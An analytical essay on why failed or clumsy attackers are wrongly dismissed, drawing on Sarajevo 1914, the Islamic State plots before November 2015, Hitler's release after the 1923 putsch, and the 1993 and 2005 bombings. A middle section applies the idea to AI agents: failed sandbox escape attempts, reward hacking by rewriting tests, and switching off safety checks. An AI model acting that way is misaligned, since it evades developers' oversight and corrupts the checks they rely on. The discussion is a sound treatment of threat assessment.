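# Dismissing amateurish attackers as harmless because their first attempts failed

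## What is the mistake, and what counts as making it?

People who work to prevent attacks, such as police officers, intelligence analysts and computer security staff, often have to judge an attacker by a failed attempt. The attempt shows that the attacker wanted to do harm but couldn't on that occasion. The mistake is to conclude that the attacker is incompetent and therefore harmless, even though he still wants to do harm and may try again. The same question has recently come up about AI systems that act on their own and often get things wrong.

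### Sarajevo, 28 June 1914

On 28 June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, drove through Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia, in an open car. Six men whom Serbian nationalists had helped to arm waited along the quay. Their tradecraft (the practical skills of secret work, such as avoiding notice and building a working device) was poor. On the way from Belgrade one of them, Nedeljko Čabrinović, had broken secrecy so often that his companions took away his weapons. He then got talking to a Sarajevo police detective who knew his father, and the detective told him the date of the visit. On the day, the first two men did nothing. Čabrinović, the third, threw his bomb at about ten past ten. It bounced off the folded roof of the Archduke's car and exploded under the car behind, injuring two of its passengers and about twenty bystanders. He swallowed cyanide, which only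 made him vomit, and jumped into a river too shallow to drown in. The other three let the car go by.

The Archduke went on to the town hall, where the mayor gave his welcome speech. At 10.45, according to *Sarajevo Incident* (Foster, 2019), the cars set off again along the same quay, this time to visit the wounded in hospital. Nobody had told the drivers about the change of route. The Archduke's driver turned off the quay, as originally planned, and stopped to reverse a few paces from Gavrilo Princip, another of the six. Princip fired twice, and by eleven the Archduke and his wife, Sophie, were dead.

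General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, who was in the car, is usually the villain of the story. In popular accounts, when the Archduke's staff wanted to wait for troops, he asked whether they thought Sarajevo was full of assassins. The line does not appear in his deposition, which the court heard at the plotters' trial that October, or in Foster's account of the discussion at the town hall, or in Ponting's in *Thirteen Days*. If he did say it, he was guessing at the number of assassins, not their skill.

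In the deposition, Potiorek said the Archduke asked him whether anything similar would happen again on the way. He answered that he hoped not, but that no security measures could prevent an attack from close range. He also recommended the quay because nobody would expect the party to take it. By this account, he had at least thought about a second attacker, though he gave it after the deaths, with his reputation at stake.

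The historians disagree about much of the rest. Potiorek stated that the Archduke himself wanted to go to the hospital, and Foster and Ponting agree, but Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, has Potiorek suggest it. Foster writes that Potiorek vetoed troops after the bomb because the garrison had no suitable dress uniforms. In Ponting's account, the Sarajevo police chief had 120 officers for a four-mile route and asked before the visit for soldiers to line it, and Potiorek objected that their uniforms were dirty. In both versions Potiorek was thinking about his career and pleasing the heir. According to *Das Attentat von Sarajevo am 28. Juni 1914*, a handout from the Heeresgeschichtliches Museum, Vienna's museum of military history, the Archduke reportedly answered earlier warnings by saying that he would not live under a glass cover and that one must trust in God. That remark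 expresses fatalism rather than a judgment about anyone's competence.

The bomb did lead to one precaution. The attack had come from the left, so Count Harrach, who owned the car, stood on the left running board during the drive to the hospital to shield the Archduke, but Princip fired from the right.

### Intent, capability and the other terms

Intent is the aim of doing something harmful or forbidden, as shown by a person's words or conduct. Capability is the skill, access and resources needed to carry out the act, and access is the easiest of these to forget. Princip was no better a shot on the Archduke's return journey than half an hour earlier, when the car went past him at speed, but now the car was standing still in front of him. Persistence means continuing with or returning to the same aim after a failure or an obstacle. Princip showed it by staying near the route with his pistol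 after the police had arrested Čabrinović.

A failed attempt is an act that was meant to cause a harmful or forbidden result but did not. A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but did not, partly by chance. Čabrinović's bomb was both. An airliner that lands safely with a cracked wing is only a near miss, because nobody was trying to crash it. The distinction is hard to apply when it is unclear at first whether an event was deliberate.

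Dismissal here means a recorded judgement that a threat is low because the attacker is incompetent. Inaction and general complacency do not count.

### Threat as intent times capability

Analysts have a standard way of putting intent and capability together. The American political scientist J. David Singer wrote it down in 1958, in an article on disarmament:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

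The idea predates Singer. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, cites declassified British and American papers from the late 1940s that already discuss the Soviet Union in terms of capability and intent. Singer used the formula to describe how governments come to feel threatened, not to measure threat. Greenhough explains in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer also drew a practical conclusion from it. The feeling of threat can fall to zero if either factor does, so handing the weapons over to the United Nations might help. By the time Greenhough met the formula, as an analyst in the defence sector, it had lost the words "perception" and "estimated" and become "threat = capability x intent". Vandepeer quotes another political scientist, Richard Betts, who put the modern version bluntly: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero".

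Few analysts actually multiply anything, and Vandepeer does not say they do. The formula is mostly a way of thinking about threats, but people who think this way do let weakness offset hostility. The Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, does this in *Assessing Threats to U.S. Vital Interests*, part of its rating of America's adversaries. It judges intent by behaviour, but is less concerned even about a provocative adversary when that adversary's abilities are very limited.

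Suppose an analyst scores intent and capability from 0 to 1 and multiplies them to measure threat. She gives a man she knows little about 0.2 for intent and 0.5 for capability, so his threat score is 0.10. He then plants a bomb that fails to go off because he wired it wrongly. She raises his intent to 0.95, since he has more or less proved it, and cuts his capability to 0.1. His threat score is now 0.095, slightly lower than before he planted the bomb. If she had cut his capability to zero, his threat score would have been zero whatever his intent.

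The product alone also doesn't show how fast the threat can grow. If T = C × I, then ∂T/∂C = I, so each unit of added capability adds I units of threat. A 0.4 rise in the man's capability would have added 0.08 to the threat at the intent she first gave him, but it adds 0.38 at the intent he has now shown. If an analyst passes on only the product, readers can't tell how much a later improvement in skill would add to the threat.

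The estimate can also be out of date, because the analyst measured capability at the last attempt and the danger lies in the next one. By then the bomber may have read up on wiring or found a better-trained accomplice, or he may just get lucky with access, as Princip did within the hour. How far a single failure should lower the estimate depends partly on how many more tries he will get. This hardly mattered for the model's original purpose of assessing states. A state needs years to build missiles and armoured divisions, so a low capability score stays roughly true for a while, but a handful of people can change their capability in a weekend. Vandepeer argues more broadly that the model is too simple for attackers who are not states, and tests it against the attacks of September 2001 in the United States, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2005 London bombings.

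A defender of the formula could reply that an analyst can estimate capability at the time of the next attempt and report both factors separately, rather than use an old score or report only the product. That seems right, and if so, the fault lies with the analyst who sees a clumsy attempt, writes down a capability close to zero and stops there.

### When a case counts

After a successful attack every earlier blunder looks like a warning, so the charge of dismissal needs a strict test. A case counts as the mistake when all of the following hold:

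1. The defenders knew of the failed attempt, or of the attacker's blunders, before the later attack.
2. They judged the threat low because of the incompetence, and there is a document, a statement or reliable testimony to prove it.
3. The same people, the same network or the same line of AI models (successive models from one developer) later succeeded.

Most cases lack proof of the judgement. A low priority in a police file counts only if the officer gave the attacker's ineptitude as a reason for it. The Sarajevo assassination does not meet this standard. Potiorek knew about the bomb, and a member of the same group killed the Archduke, but neither Potiorek's deposition nor the accounts of Foster, Ponting and Rauchensteiner report that he carried on because he thought the plotters were incompetent. He exposed the Archduke a second time for other reasons, probably including vanity and protocol.

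Counting only cases in which the attacker later succeeded leaves out every bungler whom the defenders dismissed and who never came back. These cases can therefore prove that the mistake happens, but they cannot show how often a dismissal turns out to be wrong.

A bungler can also go on to succeed for reasons other than this mistake. Sometimes nobody knew about the first attempt, so nobody could have dismissed it. Early in 1914 the plotters sent Muhamed Mehmedbašić, later the first man in the line on the quay, to kill Potiorek with a dagger and a bottle of poison. By his own account, police looking for a thief came through his train, and he took fright and threw both weapons into the lavatory.

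In other cases, an intelligence service may think a man is dangerous but be legally unable to act because it has no evidence a court would accept. It may also have more urgent threats to watch. A service that can watch fifty people and has five hundred on its list must leave most of them alone, and it may do so without thinking any of them harmless. An explanation based on priorities needs checking, though, because the service still dismissed the man if it ranked him low for seeming too inept to bother with.

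Sometimes officials also fail to pass information to the people who could use it. On 28 June Potiorek and his staff knew that the cars were to stay on the quay, but the drivers did not. Such a failure involves no judgement about the attackers.

### Why AI agents raise the same question

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code. To repair a faulty program, it may change the code, run it, read the error message and try again, perhaps for hours. An agent can also delete the wrong files or send data where it should not go, so developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting other systems.

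Misalignment means that an AI system is pursuing something its developers or users did not want. An agent that switches off a safety check to finish a job may be misaligned, while one that crashes halfway through has only failed. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

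An agent's "intent" here means only what its actions and recorded reasoning show. Recorded reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. Describing an agent's intent in this way implies nothing about its inner experience.

Agents often fail at ordinary work. They misread instructions, call tools that do not exist and repeat the same useless step. An agent this unreliable would probably bungle an escape from its sandbox too. It might try a blocked network address, guess a password wrongly and go back to its task. A developer who finds this in the logs is in much the same position as a police officer with a dud bomb, and can easily dismiss the attempt as another malfunction. In 2026, OpenAI had to make this kind of judgement about its own agents' early escape attempts.

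Bad intent is harder to infer from an AI agent's failed attempt than from a human attacker's. Hardly anyone throws a bomb at a car by accident, but an error-prone agent may well send a forbidden request by accident, so the innocent explanation deserves more weight. The AI case is more worrying on capability, because a failed bomber has to improve by his own efforts, while developers routinely replace clumsy models with better ones. If the old model's training produced the behaviour, a new model trained in a similar way may have it too.

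## How did European security services read the Islamic State's botched plots before November 2015?

On 13 November 2015 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that then held territory in Syria and Iraq, killed 130 people in Paris. Over the previous two years it had sent other fighters back to Europe, and most of them had failed. One never worked out how to set off his bombs, another shot himself in the leg, and passengers on a train overpowered a third when his gun jammed. There is little evidence that European security services dismissed these men as harmless amateurs, but officials repeatedly made the mistake of treating the plots as unconnected, and they often failed to tell each other what they knew.

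The fullest account of the early plots is a March 2016 New York Times investigation based on court files, interrogation transcripts and wiretaps, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Long before Brussels, ISIS sends terror operatives to europe*. The reporters used French domestic intelligence records to count at least 21 fighters whom the Islamic State had trained in Syria and sent back to commit mass murder. These fighters arrived alone or in pairs through 2014 and early 2015. The true number may be much higher, since the American news organisation ProPublica reports that intelligence officials estimate the group sent up to 200 operatives in the year and a half before the Paris attacks.

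### Boudina and Nemmouche, 2014

On 3 January 2014 Greek police stopped a taxi near the Turkish border. The passenger, Ibrahim Boudina, a 23-year-old Frenchman returning from Syria, had 1,500 euros and a bomb-making manual in his luggage, but there was no warrant for his arrest and the police let him go. The French already had him on a watch list and were tapping his relatives' phones. Some weeks later a caller from Syria told Boudina's mother that her son was on a mission. French police surrounded the family's block of flats near Cannes and arrested him on 11 February. In a utility cupboard they found three drinks cans containing 600 grams of TATP, an unstable explosive whose ingredients come from products such as nail polish remover and hair bleach.

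Boudina had made the explosive but not a detonator. He had pushed a filament into each can, probably as a crude fuse, and just before his arrest he was searching online for how to set off a bomb by mobile phone and where to buy firecrackers. Officials believe he planned to attack the Riviera carnival. The police learned of his technical problems only after arresting him, and there is no sign that this made them take the threat less seriously. But they missed who had sent him. His Facebook chats placed him with the Islamic State in Syria in late 2013, but investigators reported this only about two years later, on page 278 of a sealed court filing. Nobody connected him with the later cases.

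Mehdi Nemmouche, another Frenchman back from Syria, shot four people dead at the Jewish Museum of Belgium in Brussels on 24 May 2014. Belgium's deputy prosecutor, Ine Van Wymersch, told reporters that he "probably acted alone". Police found a video in which he claimed responsibility for the attack beside an Islamic State flag. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser does not date her remark, so she may have made it before she knew of the video.

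Nemmouche's phone records led to Abdelhamid Abaaoud, a Belgian with several convictions who came from Molenbeek, a poor district of Brussels, and had joined the war in Syria in 2013. According to CNN's *Tracking ISIS ambitions in Europe*, Nemmouche had called him for 24 minutes in January 2014. Van Wymersch may still have been right that only one man planned and carried out the shooting, but a lone gunman can have an organisation's support. In any case, she was talking about accomplices, not about Nemmouche's competence, and it would have been hard to call him incompetent after he had killed four people and stayed free for a week.

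Some officials were already alarmed in the summer of 2014. Before the American-led air strikes on the Islamic State began that August, one told CNN that the threat of attacks had "never been greater", not even at the time of 11 September 2001. He and others expected mainly small solo attacks, though he also wondered how far the group's leaders would try to control them.

In September 2014 the group's spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, called on Muslims everywhere to kill Europeans with whatever they had available, and the New York Times reporters found about two dozen linked plots in the following year. Most of the attackers had no operational tie to Syria, many had a history of mental illness, and none killed more than a handful of people. According to the reporters, analysts and officials concluded from this that the Islamic State was still far less able than al-Qaeda to strike the West.

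Of everything in these accounts, that conclusion comes closest to the mistake, because whoever reached it inferred a weak organisation from feeble attacks. But the article names nobody who held the view and quotes no document. The comparison is also mild, since a group can be much less capable than al-Qaeda and still be very dangerous. And the conclusion seems to have rested on low death tolls and the attackers' mental health rather than on their blunders.

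### Verviers, January 2015

By late 2014 Abaaoud was wanted on an international arrest warrant, but he slipped into Greece. From Athens he directed a cell in the Belgian town of Verviers by phone. Its members had guns, explosives and police uniforms, and investigators believe they meant to kill police officers. Belgian intelligence was monitoring calls from Greece, and with American and French help it traced the men to a safe house. On 15 January 2015, a week after the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris, commandos stormed the house, killed two men and captured a third.

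Abaaoud escaped because the Belgian and Greek services failed to coordinate, not because anyone had underestimated him. Fenech and Pietrasanta (2016) write in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête relative aux moyens mis*, the report of a French parliamentary inquiry into the 2015 attacks, that the two services had planned to act together, but the Belgians moved too soon. The Greek police heard too late and rounded up large numbers of people in central Athens around the location of his phone. He threw the phone away and fled back to Syria.

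France's foreign intelligence service had been following Abaaoud's network since that January. The domestic service, the DGSI, also knew of him but did not make him a priority until the summer. Its head, Patrick Calvar, told the inquiry that this was because Abaaoud was neither French nor living in France, and the DGSI was already dealing with many French citizens in Syria who wanted to attack the country. He did not cite ineptitude as a reason. Like General Potiorek in 1914, Calvar was explaining himself after the deaths and had a reputation to protect, but he was under oath and nothing in the inquiry's account contradicts him.

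### Villejuif, the Thalys and Reda Hame

In the spring of 2015 Abaaoud and his colleagues began sending hurriedly trained recruits to attack alone. In April Sid Ahmed Ghlam, a computing student, set out to open fire on a church in Villejuif, south of Paris, but shot himself in the leg. In August Ayoub El Khazzani tried to open fire on passengers on a Thalys high-speed train, but his weapon jammed and they tackled him. French anti-terrorist police later reported that Abaaoud had given Ghlam his orders, and officials say Abaaoud sent Khazzani too.

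The DGSI took even these two plots, the easiest to laugh at, as evidence that Abaaoud was dangerous. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Patrick Calvar* (2016), the record of his evidence to the lower house of the French parliament, Calvar says that Abaaoud's involvement in so many failed plots led his service to warn how dangerous he was after the Thalys attack that summer.

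Marc Trévidic, an investigating judge who handled terrorism cases until the end of August 2015, went further and concluded that the small attacks were low-effort cover for something bigger. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Marc Trévidic* (2016), he was puzzled that Abaaoud had sent one gunman onto the Thalys when he could have sent three. He reasoned that the planners would welcome a successful small attack, but that even a failed one would occupy investigators while a larger attack was prepared. He said al-Qaeda had used the same technique. Investigators were certainly stretched, since about 70 per cent of those in counter-terrorism were assigned solely to the January attacks after they happened, and Trévidic had to cancel or postpone operations in his other cases.

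He gave this evidence five months after the Paris attacks, and hindsight may have affected his memory. But he had already told the magazine Paris Match, in an interview published on 30 September 2015, that France could not prevent an attack of that kind.

Reda Hame, a computer technician from Paris, was perhaps the easiest of the plotters to ridicule. Abaaoud gave him three days of weapons training in Syria in June 2015. Hame hurt his thumb loading the rifle, fired into the air and set the grass alight, then threw a grenade too short and was hit by some of the shrapnel. Abaaoud sent him home anyway, with 2,000 euros and an encryption program on a USB stick. French police arrested him in August after another recruit informed on him. On 15 August he told Trévidic that the group planned to attack a rock concert in France, though he did not know which one.

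Hame was a hopeless gunman, but Trévidic took his warning "very seriously" because everything else Hame had said checked out. The judge thought of Rock en Seine, a large festival just outside Paris. On 28 August he left for a new post in Lille, and he could not tell the inquiry what happened to the warning after that.

### The Paris attacks and the inquiry

Eleven weeks later, teams under Abaaoud's command attacked the Stade de France, several cafés and restaurants, and the Bataclan, a concert hall. Abaaoud died five days later in a police assault in Saint-Denis, north of Paris. The attackers' suicide belts contained TATP, the explosive Boudina had failed to use successfully, and this time it went off in seven places. Two months before the attacks, Salah Abdeslam, who is thought to have handled logistics, had bought a remote device for setting off fireworks. The shop's lawyer remembered him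 because, unlike other customers, he did not ask how it worked.

The men who carried out the November attacks were not the ones who had bungled the earlier plots. The team had formed in Syria, where some of its members had fought for years. This makes it hard to judge a network by its failures. Ghlam's wound was much better evidence about Ghlam himself than about Abaaoud, who had better people and was keeping them for another operation. Militants learn from their failures less than one might expect, but the network did not need to do so to succeed in November.

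Calvar called the attacks of 2015 an overall failure of intelligence. Fenech and Pietrasanta attribute that failure mainly to organisation. France had too many services, each with its own files, and three separate bodies to coordinate them. All the French citizens who attacked France that year were already known to the courts, the prisons or the intelligence services. The inquiry proposed a single national counter-terrorism agency with a shared database. It does not say that the authorities lost sight of the attackers because they looked inept.

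The report came closest to finding that officials had dismissed an attacker because of an earlier failure in the case of Samy Amimour, one of the Bataclan gunmen. In October 2012 the domestic intelligence service questioned him about a plan to go to Syria. A judge then placed him under court supervision and banned him from leaving France, but he left in September 2013. Calvar said that the law had barred his officers from using intelligence techniques on anyone under formal investigation. Pietrasanta, who wrote the report, thought that this was only part of the explanation and that the authorities had also paid too little attention to how dangerous Amimour was. But nothing suggests that they underestimated him because his first attempt had failed.

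### Incompetent, isolated or simply not reported

Applied to each plot, the three-part test gives the following results.

| Plot | Known before November 2015? | Threat judged low because of incompetence? | Later success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudina, February 2014 | Yes | No evidence; police arrested him | Yes, if the whole Islamic State counts as the network |
| Nemmouche, May 2014 | Yes, but his attack succeeded | No; the prosecutor said he probably acted alone | Yes, through Abaaoud |
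| Verviers, January 2015 | Yes | No; commandos stormed the house | Yes, through Abaaoud |
| Villejuif, April 2015 | Yes | No evidence; the DGSI linked it to Abaaoud | Yes, through Abaaoud |
| Thalys, August 2015 | Yes | No; the DGSI gave warning about Abaaoud | Yes, through Abaaoud |

No plot meets the second condition. The only evidence of contempt is the unnamed officials' view that the Islamic State lagged far behind al-Qaeda, which was about the group rather than any plot.

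The evidence that officials saw the plots as isolated is much better. The New York Times reporters write that local authorities described one plot after another as isolated or random, and Van Wymersch's remark is an example from a named source. Even after the November attacks, Fenech and Pietrasanta's July 2016 report discussed Villejuif and the Thalys as part of a more individual, lower-intensity threat from radicalised Salafists (followers of a strict form of Islam), distinct from the threat from men the Islamic State had trained. Yet the same report quotes Calvar linking Abaaoud to Ghlam.

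Wrongly assuming that a failed attacker acted alone can produce the same false comfort as contempt for him, even in an official who respects his skill. When a man who really is alone goes to prison, the threat from him is over for the time being. But if somebody sent him, the sender still intends to attack and can try again with somebody else.

The best-documented failures were in passing on information. When Nemmouche landed at Frankfurt in March 2014, German officials saw a French alert on him but told the French only after he had left the airport. In September 2015 Austrian police stopped and released a car in which Abdeslam was driving the network's bomb-maker, who had a forged Belgian identity card. The Belgians heard about the stop months later, after the attacks. On the morning after the attacks, French gendarmes stopped Abdeslam on his way back to Belgium and let him go.

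The two accounts of those stops seem to conflict. Fenech and Pietrasanta write that Belgium had not entered his radicalisation in the Schengen Information System, the database that European police forces share. ProPublica reports that he already had a national security alert there in September. The officers who stopped him either lacked the information or did not act on it.

The services also deserve credit for some of the failures. Calvar told the Assemblée nationale that the DGSI had prevented 15 plots and arrested more than 350 people since the Syrian crisis began. Boudina, the Verviers cell and Hame all failed at least partly because police intervened before they could attack, so their failures can't be attributed to incompetence alone.

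Much of what now looks obvious was harder to see at the time. Michael S. Smith, an American consultant who had briefed his government on the Islamic State, told the New York Times that the signals were "deafening by mid-2014", but that interview was published after the attacks in Paris and Brussels. Hame's warning did not name a target. Egyptian authorities had reported a supposed plan to attack the Bataclan in 2009, but a French judge had closed that case for lack of evidence, and Trévidic had never worked on it. Calvar knew by the late summer of 2015 that Abaaoud wanted to attack, but asked the inquiry how he was supposed to stop a man in Syria.

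In Belgium the problem was a shortage of staff. In October 2015 an overworked police squad reopened its file on Mohamed Abrini, a boyhood friend of Abaaoud's, and hid a camera outside his home. On 11 November the camera filmed him getting into a car to join the convoy to Paris, but nobody was following him.

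## Which other bungling plotters were written off before they succeeded?

The European services rarely dismissed the Islamic State's failed attackers as harmless, but other authorities may have done worse. Bavaria released Adolf Hitler from prison thirteen months after his failed coup. The FBI stopped working with its informant among the men who later bombed the World Trade Center in New York. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, photographed two of the 2005 London bombers but did not pursue them. Critics say officials in all three cases did not take the plotters seriously, but the evidence for this is weaker than the stories suggest.

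### Hitler after the putsch

On the evening of 8 November 1923, Hitler, the leader of the Nazi party, burst into a Munich beer hall with armed followers. Gustav von Kahr, who ruled Bavaria with near-dictatorial powers, was speaking to about 3,000 people. Hitler stood on a chair, fired his pistol at the ceiling and announced a national revolution. To overthrow the government in Berlin, he needed the support of Kahr, Otto von Lossow, who headed the army in Bavaria, and Hans von Seisser, who headed the state police. He took the three men into a side room, waved his pistol and told them to join him. They eventually agreed, but Hitler's ally General Erich Ludendorff let them leave on their word as officers, and they turned against Hitler.

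Kershaw (1998), in *Hitler, 1889-1936*, writes that Hitler's putsch had failed by midnight, though its leaders had not fully realised it. They sat arguing, gave their troops no orders for hours, and the next day led about 2,000 men through the city with no clear aim. When they reached a police cordon, somebody fired, and in less than a minute fourteen putschists and four policemen were dead. The police arrested Hitler two days later at a friend's house, where he was wearing a white nightgown and had his arm in a sling.

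Some people in Munich found all this ridiculous. Members of the beer-hall audience compared it to the theatrics they associated with Latin American coups. The next morning, a worker asked some of the armed men whether their mummy had let them play with such dangerous things in the street.

The judges who tried Hitler in February and March 1924 were lenient, but they seem to have liked him rather than laughed at him. The presiding judge, Georg Neithardt, let him speak for four hours, explaining that it was impossible to interrupt such a torrent of words. A journalist heard one of the judges call him a tremendous chap. The court gave him five years for high treason, with the prospect of early release, although he was still under a good-behaviour condition imposed in January 1922 in another case Neithardt had heard. It declined to deport him to his native Austria because he had fought bravely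 for Germany and considered himself German.

The Bavarian leaders had their own reasons to fear Hitler's testimony and want a quiet trial. According to Hitler, Kahr, Lossow and Seisser had spent months discussing a march on Berlin with him, and the army in Bavaria had certainly helped to train the paramilitary groups that took part in the putsch. Hitler made clear under questioning that he would bring this up in court.

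Otto Leybold, the governor of Landsberg prison, gave the most favourable official judgement of Hitler in his report of 15 September 1924. He called Hitler modest, polite and contented, thought he had become more mature and quiet, and predicted that he would be "no agitator against the government". Leybold based this low estimate of the threat on Hitler's character rather than his incompetence. Kershaw describes the governor as warmly sympathetic to Hitler.

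Hitler was also hoping for parole on 1 October while Leybold was observing him. In July he had announced that he was withdrawing from politics and asked his supporters to stop visiting. Opposition newspapers suspected him of protecting his chances of release. Kershaw thinks this played a part, but that Hitler withdrew mainly because he couldn't control his quarrelling followers from prison. In either case, his good behaviour in prison was poor evidence of what he would do after his release.

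His aims had not changed. In Famous Trials' *Remarks of Adolf Hitler In and About Landsberg Prison*, a collection of things he reportedly said there, he concludes that he had been "far too soft up to now" and that the harshest methods were needed. But he changed his route to power. He told a follower, Kurt Lüdecke, that the party would have to hold its nose and enter parliament. His deputy Rudolf Hess later explained that the party would use its seats to obstruct parliament and make it look absurd.

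The Munich police and the state prosecutor's office did not share Leybold's confidence and argued against early release. Friedrich Tenner, the deputy head of the police, submitted a report on 23 September. Writers often cite the police reports of 1924 as a warning that Hitler would start again once he was free, but the objection that reached the newspapers was stronger, accusing him of having already started. On 26 September, according to a Reuters telegram in the New Zealand Thames Star's *Hitler Released* (1924), a court conditionally ordered his release from 1 October. Days later, *Release of Hitler* (1924), in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported that the police had blocked the order, alleging that he had helped from prison to reorganise banned groups into a single body, the Frontbann, which aimed to overthrow the constitution.

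The police probably had the details wrong. In Kershaw's account, the Frontbann was the project of Ernst Röhm, another of the putschists, and Hitler opposed it, partly because he feared losing his parole over it. But the police were right that Hitler was still dangerous, and nothing suggests that the failed beer hall putsch had reassured them.

The politicians relaxed later, because the far right did badly in the national election of 7 December. The alliance that included the Nazis won 3 per cent of the vote, less than half the far right's share in May, and its seats fell from 32 to 14. Kershaw writes that this encouraged the Bavarian government to think the danger from the extreme right had passed. Hitler left Landsberg on parole on 20 December.

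The New York Times reported, under the headline "Hitler Tamed by Prison", that Hitler's conduct in prison had convinced the authorities he was "no longer to be feared", and that he would probably retire to private life in Austria. Gnomon Chronicles' *Hitler Tamed by Prison* reproduces the article. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New York Times in 1924*, a post on an American law blog, verified the headline in the newspaper's archive and says the prediction may have seemed completely sensible at the time.

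Like Leybold's report, that article rests on Hitler's conduct. Other American coverage came closer to the mistake. *Yesterday's News*, an undergraduate study of about 200 articles in three American newspapers from 1923 and 1924, found that before the trial the papers presented Hitler as a credible political figure slightly more often than not. After his conviction, they mostly presented him as not credible and often used the failed putsch as evidence that he lacked political skill.

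Some people abroad did not think Hitler was finished. While he was still in prison, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Hitler Coming Out of Jail New Anti Jewish Push* reported speculation in antisemitic circles that he might lead a new anti-Jewish movement in Bavaria after his release.

The putsch tested only Hitler's ability to seize power by force, so its failure was little evidence of whether he could win votes. The reporters who thought him an incompetent revolutionary were partly right. Kershaw calls the planning half-baked and the improvisation dilettante, and Hitler never tried another armed coup. But his trial gave him a national audience, which helped him win votes. In April 1924, days after the verdict, the far-right alliance won 33 per cent of the vote in Munich, more than the Socialists and Communists combined.

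By December 1924 Hitler had lost most of that support, and an observer who wrote him off then was going by the latest election results. The political calm lasted until the economic crisis at the end of the decade, which nobody in 1924 could reasonably have foreseen. He became chancellor in January 1933.

### New York before February 1993

On 26 February 1993 a van bomb exploded in the garage beneath the World Trade Center, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. RANE, a risk-analysis company, wrote after a clumsy suicide bombing in Germany in July 2016 that the FBI had judged the New York group so inept that it posed little or no threat. That was before Ramzi Yousef, a professional terrorist, arrived and showed the amateurs how to build and deliver a massive bomb.

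If that is right, the case is an almost perfect example, but RANE names no document or official. The group's most famous blunder came after the bombing, when Mohammed Salameh returned to the rental office to collect his deposit on the van and was caught, so it can't have shaped anyone's opinion of the group beforehand.

The criminal trials are unlikely to provide the missing proof, because the juries had to decide what the defendants had done, not what the FBI had thought of them in 1992. *Section C* of an official review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General lists two trials. The first, from September 1993 to March 1994, dealt mainly with the bombing. The second, in 1995, was a broader case against Omar Abdel Rahman, the radical Egyptian cleric at the centre of the group, and others.

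According to *World Trade Center Bombers* (2016), a chapter on the case, the bombers were New Jersey men who had been suspected of terrorism for more than two years. One of their associates, El Sayyid Nosair, was in Attica prison in New York State. A jury had acquitted him of murder, but a judge had sentenced him on other charges.

The FBI also had a source close to them, Emad Salem, a former Egyptian army officer who had become Abdel Rahman's bodyguard. FBI agent Nancy Floyd had recommended him to another agent, John Anticev. In WNYC Studios' *Episode 2*, part of a radio series on the years before September 2001, Anticev recalls her describing Salem as a very good and trustworthy man.

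In 1992 Salem visited Nosair in prison with Nosair's cousin. According to *1000 Years Timeline* (2023), from the journalist Peter Lance's website, Nosair demanded that Salem help build bombs for "twelve Jewish locations" and kidnap the judge who had sentenced him. Salem was working without a hidden recorder, so the FBI had to rely heavily on his word. He also complained to Floyd that he could not get hold of Anticev.

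Floyd and Anticev's supervisors did not trust Salem. The Libertarian Institute's *30th Anniversary of the FBI's Biggest 'Bomb'*, an opinion piece hostile to the bureau, says that Salem repeatedly warned in mid-1992 of a catastrophic bombing, and that supervisors decided he was inventing stories and stopped paying him his $500 a week. Time magazine similarly reports that agents had been in touch with him since 1991 but did not know whether they could trust him, and that some feared he was working for Egyptian intelligence.

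These accounts describe a different error from the one RANE alleges, which is dismissing real plotters as fools. Salem's supervisors apparently doubted that the plot was real, because they doubted Salem. They had some reason to. In WNYC Studios' *Bonus Episode*, a long interview with Salem, the reporter warns that Salem makes himself the hero of his stories and that only their broad outline could be confirmed. But Salem really was inside the group, and when the FBI dropped him, it lost its best way of checking what he said.

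After the bombing, Salem claimed that he had warned the FBI and that agents could have prevented the attack if they had worked with him. *Plot Warning Is Reviewed By the F.B.I* (Blumenthal, 1993), in The New York Times, reported some officials' reply that those conversations took place half a year before the attack and months before anybody built the bomb. This answers the charge that the FBI ignored a bomb it knew about, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the FBI gave up its informant, since an informant is most useful before anyone has built a bomb.

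Yousef, who had trained with explosives in Afghanistan, entered the United States on 1 September 1992, after that summer's warnings. Anyone at the FBI who thought the group inept in July may have been right about its members at the time, but that opinion was out of date within two months.

After Nosair's arrest, investigators removed 47 boxes of papers from his house. According to Lance's timeline, the papers included Arabic writings that urged followers to attack New York's "high world buildings", but the FBI did not recognise the threat until after the bombing, allegedly because it had too few translators.

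The FBI later spent six years investigating how Anticev and others had handled their source, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. If anyone wrote that the plotters were too clumsy to matter, the inquiry might have found it. Until such a record appears, RANE's claim remains an assertion made 23 years after the event.

### London 2005

On 7 July 2005 four men blew themselves up on three London Underground trains and a bus, killing 52 people. MI5 had seen two of them, Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, the year before. The fullest account of what MI5 knew is *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009) by the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians with access to secret files.

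In early 2004 MI5 was running Operation Crevice, an investigation of a network that sent money and supplies to al-Qaeda. In February it discovered that one member, Omar Khyam, was planning to set off a large bomb in Britain. Staff at a storage depot reported 600 kilograms of fertiliser to the police, and MI5 swapped it for something inert. MI5 then eavesdropped on Khyam until the police arrested him and his associates at the end of March.

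During those weeks officers watched Khyam meet hundreds of people. Two of them, whom MI5 called Unidentified Males D and E, were Tanweer and Khan, from West Yorkshire. They met Khyam on 2 February, 28 February and 23 March. Officers photographed them at a motorway service station and followed their car home to get an address they could return to. Checks on the car led to Khan's wife and then to a "Sidique Khan", but found nothing of interest in police or MI5 records.

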